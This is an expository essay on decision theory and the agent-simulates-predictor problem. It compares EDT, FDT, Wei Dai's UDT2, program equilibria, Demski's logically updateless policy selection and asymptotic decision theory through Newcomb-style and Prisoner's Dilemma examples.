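The defence is weakest when the agent is completely certain that it will one-box. EDT can't evaluate two-boxing if its probability is exactly zero, and a proof-based agent that has proved it will one-box can find spurious proofs in favour of two-boxing. The agent therefore has to stay slightly uncertain about what it will do, or compare the options some other way.

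The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that an agent could not have this kind of certainty while deliberating. In *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) and elsewhere, he argued that an agent can't coherently assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Deliberating about an option means treating it as open. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally, and can see which option is rational, has ruled out the others and has nothing left to decide. Huttegger sets this debate aside and assumes that agents can predict their own choices while deliberating, a view that Alan Hájek defended in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

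If Levi is right, an agent can't use "I am going to one-box" as a premise until it has finished choosing, so the inference that the box is full comes too late to change its choice. This holds only if the agent doesn't reopen the question after drawing the inference, and whether its restraint would survive that reflection is a separate problem. Levi's view also has an odd consequence for an agent that has simulated a predictor it considers infallible. The agent would already know from the forecast what it will do, so it would no longer be deliberating and would have no comparison of one-boxing with two-boxing left to make.

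A more worrying possibility is that self-knowledge could cut the connection between the forecast and the choice just as a simulation does. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1980s that a reflective EDT agent will two-box in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the predictor detected in the agent must affect the agent's choice by way of its beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows what these are, its act tells it nothing more about the box. If T is the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle, then

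P(full | one-box and T) = P(full | T).

Brian Skyrms described how an agent could reach this point by deliberating. As Huttegger explains, the agent starts with some probability of one-boxing and uses it as evidence to revise its estimate of what is in the box. The revised estimate may change how it ranks the actions, which gives it new evidence about what it will choose. The agent repeats this process until it has nothing more to learn, and by then it may already have all the evidence its act could have provided.

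This argument seems to apply directly to ASP. An agent that knows its own decision theory and computing power has the same evidence as the predictor. To keep the forecast connected to its choice, it would apparently have to avoid knowing its own design as well as avoid simulating the predictor. James Joyce has argued that a decision is fully rational only if the agent is maximally informed when making it, which would rule this out. Huttegger grants that Joyce's requirement is too much to ask of agents for whom deliberation takes effort. That exception doesn't cover the ASP agent, which avoids a calculation it could do without effort.

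But the argument needs the agent's self-knowledge to settle the forecast and leave the act open. If T includes the agent's complete design, it settles both, and an agent designed to one-box again has probability zero of two-boxing. If T is only what the agent believes partway through its deliberation, a good predictor may have foreseen how the deliberation will end, and the act still carries information that T doesn't. The formula holds if the agent might accidentally depart from its design in a way the predictor couldn't anticipate. Skyrms also showed that, even under Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, deliberation doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT. In Huttegger's models the two theories agree more widely, but he finds that they still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective. So the metatickle argument doesn't show that every self-aware one-boxer will change its mind.

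An agent could also have a reason to one-box that doesn't depend on what it knows about the box. Functional decision theory (FDT) provides one, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, the boxes are transparent, and the agent can see $1,000 in one and a million in the other. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended taking both boxes to every agent that follows it, rather than what would happen if it took both itself. If FDT did recommend that, the predictor would have expected two-boxing and left out the million. So the agent takes only the million, even though it can see the $1,000 too.

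The drawback is that the agent evaluates two-boxing by imagining a situation that it can see is not its own. Given what it sees, taking both boxes would bring it $1,001,000, and CDT recommends doing so. People who think FDT's question is the wrong one to ask will say the agent leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. But if we accept that question, the agent no longer needs self-blinding. It can simulate the predictor as often as it likes, because it can leave the $1,000 even when it sees that the million is there.

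Self-blinding is useful only to agents whose choice depends on whether they know the forecast. A CDT agent two-boxes whether or not it knows the forecast, and an FDT agent one-boxes either way. An EDT agent benefits from not simulating the predictor, provided that it can recognise with little computation that simulating would be harmful, keeps some doubt about its own choice, and doesn't learn the forecast in some other way that stops its choice from being evidence about the forecast.

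## Rewriting oneself into, or delegating to, a program that cannot out-predict the predictor

An agent that can't rely on itself to leave a calculation undone could replace itself before the calculation finishes. It might rewrite itself into a successor program or delegate the decision to one. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory along these lines in January 2011 to solve what he called the unintentional simulation problem. He later reposted the text as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

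### A proof the faster player wasn't looking for

Two agents, A and B, follow UDT1 and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Both agents know that A must decide within 10^100 steps and B within 3^^^3. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27 or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s.

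B tries to work out what would follow from cooperating and from defecting. In its search, B is likely to write out A's entire run, which proves what A will do. A's move is then the same whichever action B considers, so B defects. A cannot run B, but it can see that B has time to run A and will defect whatever it finds. So A defects too, and each gets $1.

One reader of Dai's original description suggested that A's move might depend on B's, so B would find a formula for A's move instead of the move itself. Dai replied that B can run A until A's steps run out, and by then A must have returned something.

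B never decides to simulate A. In UDT1, a mathematical intuition subroutine forms the beliefs, and the theory does not optimise how this subroutine works. Banning simulation would be a poor fix, because a player who can simulate its opponent in rock-paper-scissors clearly should.

### The program K

Dai thought that A should rewrite itself into a program K instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. K works as follows:

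1. It simulates the original A and the original B, each up to a fixed time limit.
2. It checks whether each of them rewrites itself into K within that limit.
3. If both do, K cooperates.
4. Otherwise, K defects.

Step 2 requires K to recognise its own text, which a program can do with a standard technique for reproducing its own source code. K doesn't simulate itself forever, because each simulation can stop when the simulated agent turns into K.

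Suppose B now proves, intentionally or not, that A becomes K. If B doesn't become K before the time limit, A's successor will defect and B will get at most $1. If B does become K, both successors run the same program on the same two agents, so both cooperate and B gets $2. B learns from the proof how A's move depends on what B does, which gives B a reason to cooperate. If B had instead proved that A simply cooperates, B would have been tempted to defect.

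A risks little by becoming K. If B turns into a program that always cooperates or always defects, K defects, and A gets what it would have got by defecting in the first place.

The time limit must be short enough for A, the slower player, because A's successor has to finish both simulations in the steps A has left. With a limit of 10^90 steps, and 100 steps of work for each step simulated, K needs about 2 × 10^92 steps, well below A's 10^100. But B must then become K within its first 10^90 steps, however many more it has, so K gives B a reason to decide early as well as to cooperate.

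The agents must also choose the same K. If A chooses a limit of 10^90 and B chooses 10^80, they become different programs and both defect. Dai does not explain how they would settle on one version.

### Choosing a program and a time to switch

To find a theory that would lead both agents to K, Dai changed UDT1 in two ways. The agent chooses among the programs it could become, and it considers how the time it spends deciding affects the outcome. Dai thought a theory would need both changes anyway, so that agents could improve themselves and use computation efficiently. An agent using UDT1 chooses an output, one using UDT1.1 chooses a policy, and one using the new theory, UDT2, chooses a program and when to switch to it.

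Call the agent's present program S and its input X. Dai suggested this procedure:

1. A mathematical intuition module runs continuously and refines its beliefs about mathematical statements.
2. S interrupts the module at intervals.
3. During each interrupt, S asks the module about the consequences of every statement of the form "S, given input X, becomes program T at time t", where t is the time at which the interrupt ends.
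4. S selects the T with the highest expected utility and returns whatever T returns on X.
5. One possible T amounts to "let the module run for another period, then ask again". S keeps thinking for as long as this option scores highest.

If we treat each statement as a condition and write E_t for an expectation based on the module's beliefs at time t, S selects

T* = argmax over T of E_t[ U | S becomes T at time t ].

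Dai expected UDT2 to also handle the coordination problem that motivated UDT1.1. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each pick one of two options without communicating, and each gets $10 only if their picks differ. Copy 1 can become the program "pick the first option if your number is 1, otherwise pick the second". This works if the module predicts that copy 2 will tend to become whatever program copy 1 becomes. UDT2 does not need the built-in instruction that makes UDT1.1 ignore its input until it has chosen a policy.

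### Applying UDT2 to agent simulates predictor

Dai wrote that he thought UDT2 also solved ASP, but he skipped the details. What follows is a reconstruction.

Suppose that it takes a million steps to run the predictor, and that S's first interrupt ends at step 1,000. The module has not derived the forecast by then. From a description of the predictor, it believes that the predictor is right 95% of the time about how S will end up choosing. S can then compare its options:

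| What S does at step 1,000 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| becomes "return one-box" | 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 |
| becomes "return two-box" | 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000 |
| keeps thinking, derives the forecast and two-boxes | 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000 |

S becomes "return one-box". If a predictor can follow S for 1,000 steps and read the resulting program, it forecasts one-boxing and fills the box. The module has stopped running, so S never reaches the millionth step or learns the forecast.

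The comparison depends on the module correctly predicting how S would behave later. If the module wrongly predicts that S will one-box even after S has derived the forecast, it also assigns further thought a value of $950,000. S might then keep thinking and reach its next interrupt with the forecast already derived.

Now suppose that the predictor takes only 500 steps to run, or that the module happens on a shortcut, so that it derives the forecast before the first interrupt. Let p₁ be the probability that the box is full if S becomes "return one-box", and p₂ the probability that it is full if S becomes "return two-box". One-boxing scores higher only if

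p₁ × $1,000,000 > p₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which means that p₁ − p₂ must be greater than 0.001. The difference was 0.9 in the example above. Once the module has derived the forecast, p₁ and p₂ are equal, so "return two-box" wins by $1,000 and UDT2 does no better than UDT1.

UDT2 offers no protection before its first interrupt, and the designer chooses when that happens. A very early interrupt is also risky, because S would choose a successor using estimates the module has barely begun to refine. If those estimates still put the predictor's accuracy at chance, the module would rank "return two-box" above "return one-box", and S might permanently replace itself with "return two-box".

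### Dai's doubts and the missing definition

In January 2011 Dai called UDT2 the most promising approach he knew for fixing some of UDT1's problems, though he said it was not entirely clear how to make it more precise. When he reposted the text, he added that he was no longer very happy with the idea.

UDT2's lack of a definition came up again in the comments on Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which describes a method that uses an early stage of reasoning to decide how to act on the results of later reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought this sounded very close to UDT2 and asked whether it got any problem right that UDT2 got wrong. Demski didn't expect that it did, but said that his method, unlike UDT2, could be defined precisely.

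He also described his method as mostly updateless and took UDT2 to be totally updateless. Dai's procedure does not fit that last description well, because at each interrupt S relies on whatever the module has derived so far. This is why deriving the forecast early does so much damage.

One gap is that there are infinitely many programs T, and S cannot score them all before an interrupt ends. Scoring more of them takes longer, which changes the time t in every statement S is trying to score. Another gap is that the module has to work out what would happen if S became a program that it will not in fact become, which raises the problem of logical counterfactuals again, with programs in place of actions.

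### Whether the successor has to be weak

In the reconstruction, S turns into a program that cannot predict anything. But a successor could keep all of S's abilities and add a rule to one-box in this problem whatever it learns. Whether that works depends on how the predictor makes its forecast.

One predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and checks only whether the agent's machine is powerful enough to run the predictor. If it is, this predictor forecasts two-boxing. Another predictor reads the program that will make the choice and works out what that program returns.

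| Successor | Predictor checks computing power | Predictor reads the program |
|---|---|---|
| UDT on a weak machine | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| "return one-box" on a weak machine | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| "return one-box" on a powerful machine | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| UDT on a powerful machine, with a rule to one-box here | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| UDT on a powerful machine, without the rule | $1,000 | $1,000 |

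The successor has to be weak to get the money only if the predictor judges it by its computing power. A powerful successor that follows the one-boxing rule does worst against such a predictor, because it finds the box empty and also leaves the $1,000 behind. If the predictor reads the program, the successor can have any amount of computing power, as long as its code visibly fixes the choice to one-box.

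Drescher's predictor considers both the agent's computing power and its decision theory. It needs both, because a predictor that looked only at power would fill the box for a weak machine running "return two-box", which would then collect $1,001,000. A weak agent that follows CDT would also two-box. Computing power helps predict the choice only of an agent whose theory recommends one-boxing when the agent can't derive the forecast.

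In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the predictor that defeats LaVictoire's simulating agent searches for a ZFC proof of what the agent's program will do. Suppose we add a line before the agent's own search that returns "one-box" if the agent faces this problem. ZFC can then prove in a few steps that the agent one-boxes, without considering the search that follows. The predictor therefore fills the box, and the agent can still search without limit in every other problem.

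A weak successor therefore gets the same million but can earn less afterward. If a later task is worth $50,000 and needs long calculations, the powerful successor with the rule gets $1,050,000 in total and the weak one gets $1,000,000. UDT2 has no general preference for weak successors, and in Dai's problem with the million boxes it should pick a successor that is hard to predict.

An agent has to adopt a rule for a particular problem before it derives the forecast, and one commenter on ASP devised a case in which it can't. The agent receives an encrypted description of the problem, and the key is a complete simulation of the predictor. Until it has run the predictor, the agent doesn't know that there are any boxes, so it has no reason to turn into a program that one-boxes in this problem. A successor too weak to simulate the predictor couldn't read the description.

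The person whose algorithm this was meant to test had no good answer at first, but later suggested that the agent might use the simulation to understand the problem while refusing to use it to model the predictor. An agent could adopt that more general restriction before it met any predictor. It would then rely on a powerful successor not to misuse the forecast it has, which makes delegation similar to logical updatelessness.

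### What the predictor must be able to see, and when

If the agent rewrites itself before the predictor examines it, the predictor only needs to read the successor, and the rewriting causes the box to be full. A CDT agent that expected to meet the predictor would therefore rewrite itself too, giving up $1,000 to gain $1,000,000, so UDT2 would not be needed in this case.

UDT2 matters when the agent begins to deliberate after the predictor has finished. The predictor must then have forecast both that S will rewrite itself into T and that T one-boxes. It may be unable to do this if S takes too long to switch or T is too complicated. A CDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself after the predictor has finished.

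The predictor also has to establish that the program won't change its answer after setting it. A program might set its answer to "one-box" in its first line and reconsider it in its last. Once the predictor has established that nothing later alters the answer, it can ignore everything else the program calculates. For example, if the agent fixes its choice at step 1,000 and spends the next trillion steps simulating the predictor, the predictor needs to follow only the first thousand steps.

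The rule can pay even if the predictor rarely recognises it. Suppose the predictor notices the rule with probability v and otherwise treats the agent as an ordinary two-boxer. An agent with the rule then gets v × $1,000,000 on average, while an agent without it gets $1,000, so the rule pays if v is above one in a thousand. Like the earlier figures for abstaining, these averages compare agent designs rather than individual acts.

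### Precedents in game theory

Game theorists had already studied players with limited powers and players that can read each other's programs. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman considered two players who play the game a fixed number of times. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, players with no limits on their strategies defect in every round. Defecting is always better in the last round, so a player has nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Neyman showed that cooperation becomes possible if the complexity of the players' strategies has a limit, even a very large one.

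His survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* measures complexity by the size of an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. An automaton needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. If two of these play 100 rounds with the payoffs used above, a player could gain only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the 100th. Against an opponent that keeps cooperating, this takes 100 states, because an automaton that returns to an earlier state repeats itself from then on. If neither player can have more than 50 states, neither can gain by defecting.

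Neyman's results also cover much larger automata. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, cooperation is possible if the limit on just one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, provided both players' limits are at least the number of rounds. This is the closest of these results to the idea of a deliberately weak successor, because a limit on one player can benefit both. But the rules of the game, not the players, set the limit, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the limit makes no difference, because an automaton with one state can defect.

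Extra power does help in games where a player wants to be unpredictable. Neyman reports results by Elchanan Ben-Porath on repeated matching pennies. A player with n states can choose its automaton at random, and its opponent then needs roughly 2^n states to exploit that player reliably over a long game. If n is 100, the opponent needs about 10^30 states.

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) dealt with the single-round game. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program. Suppose both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1 instead of $2, so neither gains by switching. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* traces games between submitted programs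 back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

K resembles Tennenholtz's program, but K has to simulate A and B to find the programs they turn into before it can compare them. Tennenholtz's program only compares two texts, which takes hardly any computation. Even with 3^^^3 steps to study the opponent, its author would have no better program to submit. This supports the view that a visible fixed choice can secure cooperation without the agent having limited computing power. Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, like K, because a single extra space in one of the texts would make both programs defect.

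Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. They do this by punishing any player whose program differs from the agreed one. (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that work only by simulating each other cannot reach some of these outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.) In the game where two players write numbers that may total at most 10, an opponent who writes 10 leaves the other player with nothing. So a $9 and $1 split and a $5 each split can both be equilibria between programs.

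The players therefore can't determine which split to choose by reading each other's programs. Each would like to become the simple program "write 9" and leave the other to respond with 1, but if both do this, the total is 18 and neither gets anything. An agent in ASP has no such rival, so any number of agents can become programs that visibly one-box, and each will find the box full.

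## Logical updatelessness: choosing a policy before the fact is derived

An agent that adopts a one-boxing rule early enough can keep all its computing power and still find the box full. Logical updatelessness generalizes this approach. The agent follows the policy it would have chosen before deriving certain logical facts, even after it has derived them. It can think for as long as it likes because it decided at an earlier stage of its reasoning how to use the results.

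Let m be an early stage of the agent's reasoning and n a much later one, and write E_m and E_n for the payoffs it expects at each stage. Three kinds of agent then choose as follows:

- An agent that stops early takes the action a with the highest E_m[U | the agent does a].
- An agent that thinks on and updates takes the action a with the highest E_n[U | the agent does a].
- A logically updateless agent finds the policy p with the highest E_m[U | the agent follows p], continues to stage n, and does what p prescribes for the beliefs it has by then.

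The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what the logically updateless agent gains from the extra thinking. Its policy might be to work out how likely the other player is to cooperate, then cooperate with the same probability. With the payoffs used earlier ($2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, $3 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator), another player who cooperates with probability c can expect

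2c² + 3c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + c dollars.

That player does best by always cooperating. An agent that stopped at stage m might not know enough about the other player to match it. An agent that updated at stage n would treat the other player's move as fixed, and so would defect.

### A resolve that only an early stage can value

Abram Demski described how this could work in ASP in a reply to a forum question titled *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* An agent that has thought only briefly can decide to one-box if it later finds a proof that the predictor expects it to two-box, which would make the prediction false. This policy makes the predictor less likely to find such a proof. Demski called the example speculative because he had not written up an agent that does this.

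The resolve covers only one of the two forecasts the agent might find, so its value depends on what the agent does about the other. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Forecasts that would be correct | Payoff | Payoff once the agent has derived a two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| always one-box | one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| always two-box | two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| do what the forecast says | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000 |
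| do the opposite | neither | $1,001,000 or $0 | $0 |

An agent that does whatever the predictor forecasts will make either forecast correct, so a correct predictor could forecast two-boxing and leave the box empty. Adding Demski's resolve changes this policy to "always one-box", so one-boxing is then the only correct forecast.

The last column shows why an agent that has already found the proof sees no reason to keep the resolve. The agent gives a two-boxing forecast a probability of 1, and supposing that it follows a different policy doesn't change that probability, so keeping the resolve appears to lose it $1,000. At the early stage, the forecast was still uncertain and varied with the policy, so "always one-box" had the higher expected payoff.

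*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes ASP from counterfactual mugging by who benefits. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. In ASP, the post argues, the gain goes to the agent itself, in the situation it is in. That is true of an agent that one-boxes and finds the million dollars, but an agent that had derived a two-boxing forecast would lose $1,000 by one-boxing anyway. The policy is still worthwhile because a reliable predictor rarely or never puts an agent committed to one-boxing in that position.

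### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

A logical inductor seems well suited to such an agent because it has explicit beliefs at every stage. But Scott Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* why it is not enough to run the inductor to stage n and take the action with the highest expected payoff.

One obstacle is that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, so its beliefs about them can stay wrong forever. A standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random to see what happens, but this gives misleading results when a predictor is involved.

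Suppose the agent faces ASP repeatedly and usually one-boxes. The predictor can't tell in advance which rounds the agent will use for exploration, so it fills the box every time. When the agent explores by two-boxing, it gets $1,001,000 and learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. It starts to two-box regularly, and the predictor learns this and stops filling the box. Two-boxing still looks $1,000 better in every round, so the agent keeps doing it. The agent learned the value of two-boxing from rounds in which the predictor couldn't foresee its choice, but the predictor can foresee its regular choice.

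Garrabrant's other obstacle is the lack of updatelessness for computations. In his example, an agent takes either $5 or $10 and knows a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know b. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. An agent that sees b = 1 can't change what it would have done had b been 0, and one that sees b = 0 gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes $10 either way. Before learning b, it would rather commit to taking $5 if b is 0 and $10 if b is 1, which is worth (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50 on average. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who act the same whether or not they have a secret to keep.

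UDT finds the better policy by using the agent's prior. A logical inductor has no prior to go back to, because its beliefs don't have the form of a prior plus evidence. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to supply one with a universal inductor, which is uncertain about which mathematical theory it is in but can still be confident about the results of calculations. For example, a short rule generates the digits of pi, so a powerful universal inductor that has seen the early digits will assign high probability to the correct later ones, whether or not it has learned any arithmetic.

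In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski asked whether solving the problem of untaken actions would also provide updatelessness. His substitute for updatelessness relied on a trusted system for logical counterfactuals, which nobody had. His later proposal needs no such system and instead uses an early stage of the inductor in place of the missing prior, an approach that *Predictable Exploration* calls "a hackish version of logical updatelessness".

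### The policy-selection algorithm

Demski's algorithm of December 2017 deals with a sequence of problems numbered by n. On problem n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs a logical inductor to stage m = f(n), where f(n) is far below n. For example, f(n) could be log n.
2. Using its beliefs at that stage, it estimates the expected payoff of each policy in a set C_n.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, except on rare exploration rounds, when it selects one at random.
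4. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
5. It gives the resulting beliefs, P_n, to the selected policy and takes the action the policy returns.

In symbols,

best_n = argmax over p in C_n of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]

policy_n = a random member of C_n if exploring, and best_n otherwise

A(n) = policy_n(P_n).

A policy p is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action. U(x) is the payoff on problem x, policy(x) is the policy the agent uses on that problem, and A(n) is the agent's action on problem n. The agent tries to maximise each problem's payoff separately, not the total over the sequence.

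The formula uses an unknown number x because n may be too large for the inductor to have sensible beliefs about at stage m, since a sentence that mentions n could be so long that no trader is trading it yet. The agent therefore considers any problem whose early stage is m. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, then m = 20 covers every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The agent selects one policy for an unknown problem in that range, and the policy can look up the real n later. The usual inductor can't be exploited by polynomial-time traders. Demski assumes one that exponential-time traders can't exploit either, so that its early beliefs about such sentences are good enough.

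Exploration provides the early stage with evidence about policies it would otherwise never try. Because the agent sometimes takes the $10 bill and sees the result, it can't go on believing that doing so is harmful, and it eventually takes the $10 instead of the $5.

The agent must be unable to foresee its own exploration at stage m. It can do this by exploring exactly when the stage-m inductor assigns "the agent explores on this problem" a probability below some small number ε. Traders could profit by betting on exploration if the probability were reliably below ε, since the agent would always explore, or by betting against it if the probability were reliably above ε, since the agent would never explore. So the probability settles near ε, and the inductor can't predict which problems the agent will explore on.

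But anyone who runs the same inductor slightly further can find that probability and see whether the agent explores. A predictor with more time than m can therefore foresee the exploration, so the agent learns what happens when it follows a policy predictably. *Predictable Exploration* recommends exploring over policies for this reason. An agent that explored by predictably cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma might only learn that others exploit it. If it instead explored by predictably matching the other player's probability of cooperation, it could learn that this encourages cooperation.

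The set C_n must grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it can't grow too fast. Suppose it contains a thousand poorly understood policies that are all equally good. The agent will choose the one with the highest estimate, which it has probably overestimated. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader has time to find the highest estimates and profit by betting that they are too high, which corrects them. Demski did not calculate the required growth rate but thought some rate would probably work.

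Since a policy can be any program, it could ignore P_n and do its own reasoning, much like a successor in Dai's UDT2. Demski observed that most of the interesting policies are short calculations that leave the hard reasoning to the inductor. For example, "take the action with the highest expected payoff at stage n" only requires comparing a few numbers. Selecting this policy amounts to updating on everything, so a policy-selection agent can still update normally where that is best. When Stuart Armstrong suggested committing in advance to ignore a particular fact, Demski replied that not every fact should simply be ignored or updated on, and that a policy specifies how to react to each fact.

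The early stage fixes the policy permanently. Whether the agent would later want to replace it is a separate question. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies a related question for several versions of UDT.

### Agent simulates predictor with logical inductors

In LaVictoire's models, the agent could search for longer and the predictor had stronger axioms. A logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the theorems of stronger systems, so stronger axioms are no longer a separate advantage, and Demski defines ASP by running time alone. The agent has time to compute P_n. The predictor runs the inductor only to stage g(n), which is less than n, and bases its forecast on the inductor's probability of one-boxing at that stage.

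If the agent settles on always one-boxing or always two-boxing, the predictor eventually forecasts its choice correctly. If g(n) is small enough, the agent can also calculate exactly what the predictor does. Suppose f(n) is log₂ n and g(n) is the square root of n. On problem 2^40, the agent selects its policy at stage 40, the predictor makes its forecast at stage 1,048,576, and the agent continues to about stage 1.1 trillion. By then the agent can know the forecast, but its policy already determines how it will respond.

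This works only if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n) that the predictor can reproduce the whole calculation that selects the policy, and then respond to that policy. When the agent explores by selecting "always one-box", the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000, whereas when it selects "always two-box", it gets $1,000. The early stage learns from such cases to select one-boxing.

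If f(n) is too large, the predictor can't simulate the policy selection, so its forecast depends less on the policy. If the agent can already calculate the forecast at stage f(n), it expects the same forecast whatever policy it selects, so it expects two-boxing to earn $1,000 more. With f(n) = n, the algorithm does no better than an agent that updates on everything. A very small f(n) is also a problem, because the agent's early beliefs may be unreasonable.

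The best policy also depends on how the predictor turns its confidence into money. Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and suppose the predictor estimates q correctly. One predictor fills the box only if its confidence is above 95%. The agent then expects

- (1 − q) × $1,000 if q is at most 0.95
- $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 if q is above 0.95.

It does best by one-boxing slightly more than 95% of the time, for an average of just under $1,000,050. Always one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

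The extra $50 is a small reward for the risk of going so close to the cutoff. Lowering q from 0.96 to 0.951 gains $9 on average, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an empty box by less than about nine in a million. The agent also needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee by stage g(n). If the predictor could tell which rounds the agent would two-box on, it would leave the box empty on those rounds, and the agent would lose $999,000 on each.

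Another predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, which is q × $1,000,000. The agent then expects

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000 + q × $999,000.

This is highest at q = 1, so the agent should always one-box. One-boxing 95% of the time would bring in only $950,050.

Demski applies the same reasoning to an agent whose existence depends on the forecast. Its creator examines its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If its existence is still uncertain at the early stage, it selects a policy of planting. But the designer might have given the inductor axioms about the agent, or data from the agent's senses, that let it infer at once that the agent exists, and policy selection would then come too late.

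### Why an early stage can trust the predictor

Unlike a proof-based agent, a logical inductor doesn't need a proof that the predictor won't make a mistake in order to decide safely when to stop. Suppose a stronger system keeps proving sentences that the inductor can later check. Traders that bet on its theorems make money and gain influence over prices. The inductor eventually assigns high probabilities to further theorems of the same kind before it can check them, although it has no proof that the system is sound. In repeated ASP, it can also learn from simpler problems whose forecasts and choices it has already calculated. By stage m, it may be confident that the predictor will be right about problem n while still being very uncertain what the forecast will be.

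A proof search has no equivalent of this state, because the predictor's reliability remains an open question until the search proves it, however many correct forecasts the search has checked. This is why the commenter on *Predictable Exploration* expected an inductor to have a suitable window for choosing, though nobody in that discussion proved that one exists for every pair of running times.

An agent can also choose its policy early and keep computing. With policy selection, the same agent can ignore the forecast in ASP and use everything it has derived by stage n in other problems.

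The agent can choose its policy too early. Armstrong asked whether it could look for problems like ASP at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise such problems. He offered no principled way of choosing f, and called policy selection "just a dirty trick".

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) also uses logical inductors and one-boxes in ASP. It relies on embedders, functions that take an agent and return the payoff that agent would get. ADT consists of two algorithms, which *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls SADT and DDT. SADT takes an embedder, tries out a set of strategies in it, and copies the one with the highest expected payoff. DDT chooses the embedder with the highest expected payoff from those that appear to match the real problem.

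An embedder for ASP can put a candidate program in the agent's place and let the predictor examine it. A program that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and one that always two-boxes gets $1,000, so SADT copies the one-boxing program. SADT does this even if the real agent could calculate the forecast, because SADT never treats the forecast as fixed when it compares strategies.

The trouble comes in games such as Chicken. Suppose two ADT agents drive towards each other, and consider three embedders:

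| Embedder | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| copy | the candidate | the candidate |
| spoofer | the candidate | an ADT agent that believes it faces the candidate |
| delusion | the candidate | an ADT agent that believes it faces an ADT agent |

If the candidate is the ADT agent itself, all three describe the real game, so DDT accepts them all. It picks the spoofer, which offers the highest payoff. In the spoofer, a driver who never swerves makes the other one swerve. SADT therefore goes straight, as if it moved first. The other agent reasons the same way and does the same, so they crash.

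Whether they crash depends on which embedders the theory allows. The spoofer gives a high payoff to a simple program that always goes straight but a low payoff to an ADT agent that does the same. If agents that always act alike must get the same payoff, the spoofer isn't allowed and the argument fails. ADT's optimality results rely on conditions that this game doesn't meet, so they don't guarantee a good outcome either.

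*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* traces ADT's error to the test for whether an embedder matches reality. DDT feeds the ADT agent into the embedder, when it should feed in the strategy the agent selects. The spoofer would fail this stricter test, because a driver who goes straight against another ADT agent doesn't get the payoff the spoofer assigns.

The same weakness can appear in ASP if DDT also considers an embedder that keeps the forecast fixed and changes only the agent's action. While the agent reliably one-boxes, this embedder gives the correct payoff of $1,000,000 for the agent itself but assigns $1,001,000 to two-boxing. DDT would therefore prefer it to the embedder that recommends one-boxing. The stricter test would reject the $1,001,000 estimate, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent one-boxes. If the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, the fixed-forecast embedder matches the actual payoff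 and passes the test. The post suggests that the repair might turn ADT into an ordinary logical-inductor agent, which two-boxes in ASP.

Policy selection doesn't need a separate list of embedders, because the early stage of the inductor serves the same purpose. That stage hasn't yet derived the forecast, so it can still assign different probabilities to the forecast under different policies. In Demski's view, each stage of reasoning gives its own account of what would have happened under another policy, and some accounts are more useful than others, but none is the single correct one.

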